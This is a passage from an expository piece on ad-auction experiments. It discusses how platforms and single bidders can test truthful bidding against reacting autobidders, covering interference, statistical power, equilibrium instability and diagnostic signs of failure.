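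Li and Tang design a better test by choosing a quantity that should be the same under either rule and forcing the groups to match on it. For advertisers with return targets, value won should equal money spent, so the platform gives each advertiser a separate autobidder for each group of auctions. When the test randomises advertisers instead of auctions, the platform adds a small boost to one group's bids, recalculated every 1,000 auctions, so that each group wins its fair share. This correction gave the right sign for the effect on revenue in all three comparisons.

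A test that uses separate autobidders for the two groups of auctions is accurate in theory only if the groups are alike and the market has one equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the groups could settle in different ones, and the platform might attribute the difference to its new rule. Running the old rule in both groups first would show how large such differences are.

The budget-split test applies the same idea to budgets by creating two parallel markets, each with its own share of every campaign's budget (*A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, 2025). Liao, Kroer and colleagues explain in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2024) that the split budgets may become too small for precise results. They instead run many such tests in parallel submarkets and correct for the interference that remains, but their method is for first-price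 auctions with budgets and would need new theory for return targets.

Splitting multipliers between the test groups may not be enough to separate them if data from both groups trains the same prediction model. *BAFF* (2026) studies this interference, where data from one group affects the model in the other. A platform that wants two separate markets therefore has to consider the training data as well as the autobidders.

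### What a single bidder can do

A bidder can't give its rivals separate autobidders for its test and control auctions, so it has to change its bidding on all its auctions at once and compare total profit between periods with and without truthful bidding. The periods should come in random order, and the bidder should discard the data from the first part of each one, while rivals are still adjusting.

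Such a test takes a long time unless the gain is large. Suppose the shop's weekly profit varies by about 5% for unrelated reasons. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the shop could detect a 10% gain in about ten weeks, but detecting a 2% gain would take almost four years.

The actual variation may be larger. Besides changing one bidder's tCPA at a time, Li and Tang randomly raised or lowered every bidder's tCPA by 1% in the same dataset, and repeated this ten times. Among the 4,000 bidders that won the most value, the value a bidder won changed by more than 20% in about 3% of cases and by more than 50% in over 0.5%. The platform's revenue differed by only 0.15% between the best and worst runs, so a platform that tracked only its total revenue would hardly notice. Errors in predicted values can have the same effect as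 changes in targets.

The variation also depends on how closely bidders compete. In Li and Tang's small simulated markets, the gap between a bidder's best and worst equilibrium was largest when bidders' values were either very similar or very different. It was smaller in between, but at least a quarter of bidders still had a gap of about 30% or more.

Some advertisers deal with instability by running many copies of one campaign, which averages out random differences between them. The copies are a poor basis for a test because, according to Li and Tang, predictions are noisier at the start of a campaign and copying effectively raises the bid.

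### Signs that truthful bidding is failing

Lower profit isn't a sign that truthful bidding is unsafe, because overbidding rivals reduce profit even when truthful bidding is still best. The following observations are more informative, but each has other explanations.

| Observation | What it may mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A block test finds a more profitable bid | The auction isn't really second price | The platform overestimates the value of the slots the bidder wins |
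| Prices rise after the bidder raises its bids | The seller uses past bids to set reserves | Demand rose, or the higher bids weakened one rival and strengthened another |
| Prices fall on other slots after the bidder raises its losing bids | Rivals are running out of slack | Rivals hit their budgets, or demand fell |
| Results jump although the bidder changed nothing | The market moved to another equilibrium | Another advertiser changed its target, or the platform updated its predictions |

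The third observation is the most direct evidence that a bidder could gain by manipulating its rivals, but the bidder should repeat it in randomly chosen periods before relying on it. The bidder also has to subtract from any gain the cost of the unwanted slots it wins.

No published test has measured that gain in a live market. The AdX experiment identified constrained buyers, the bid tests hold the competition fixed, and Li and Tang's measurements of instability come from simulations of value maximisers. It is therefore unknown how much a utility maximiser loses in practice by bidding truthfully against autobidders that react. A platform could measure this loss by splitting its traffic in two, giving every rival a separate autobidder in each half, and having one manual bidder bid its value in one half and try to manipulate its rivals in the other.
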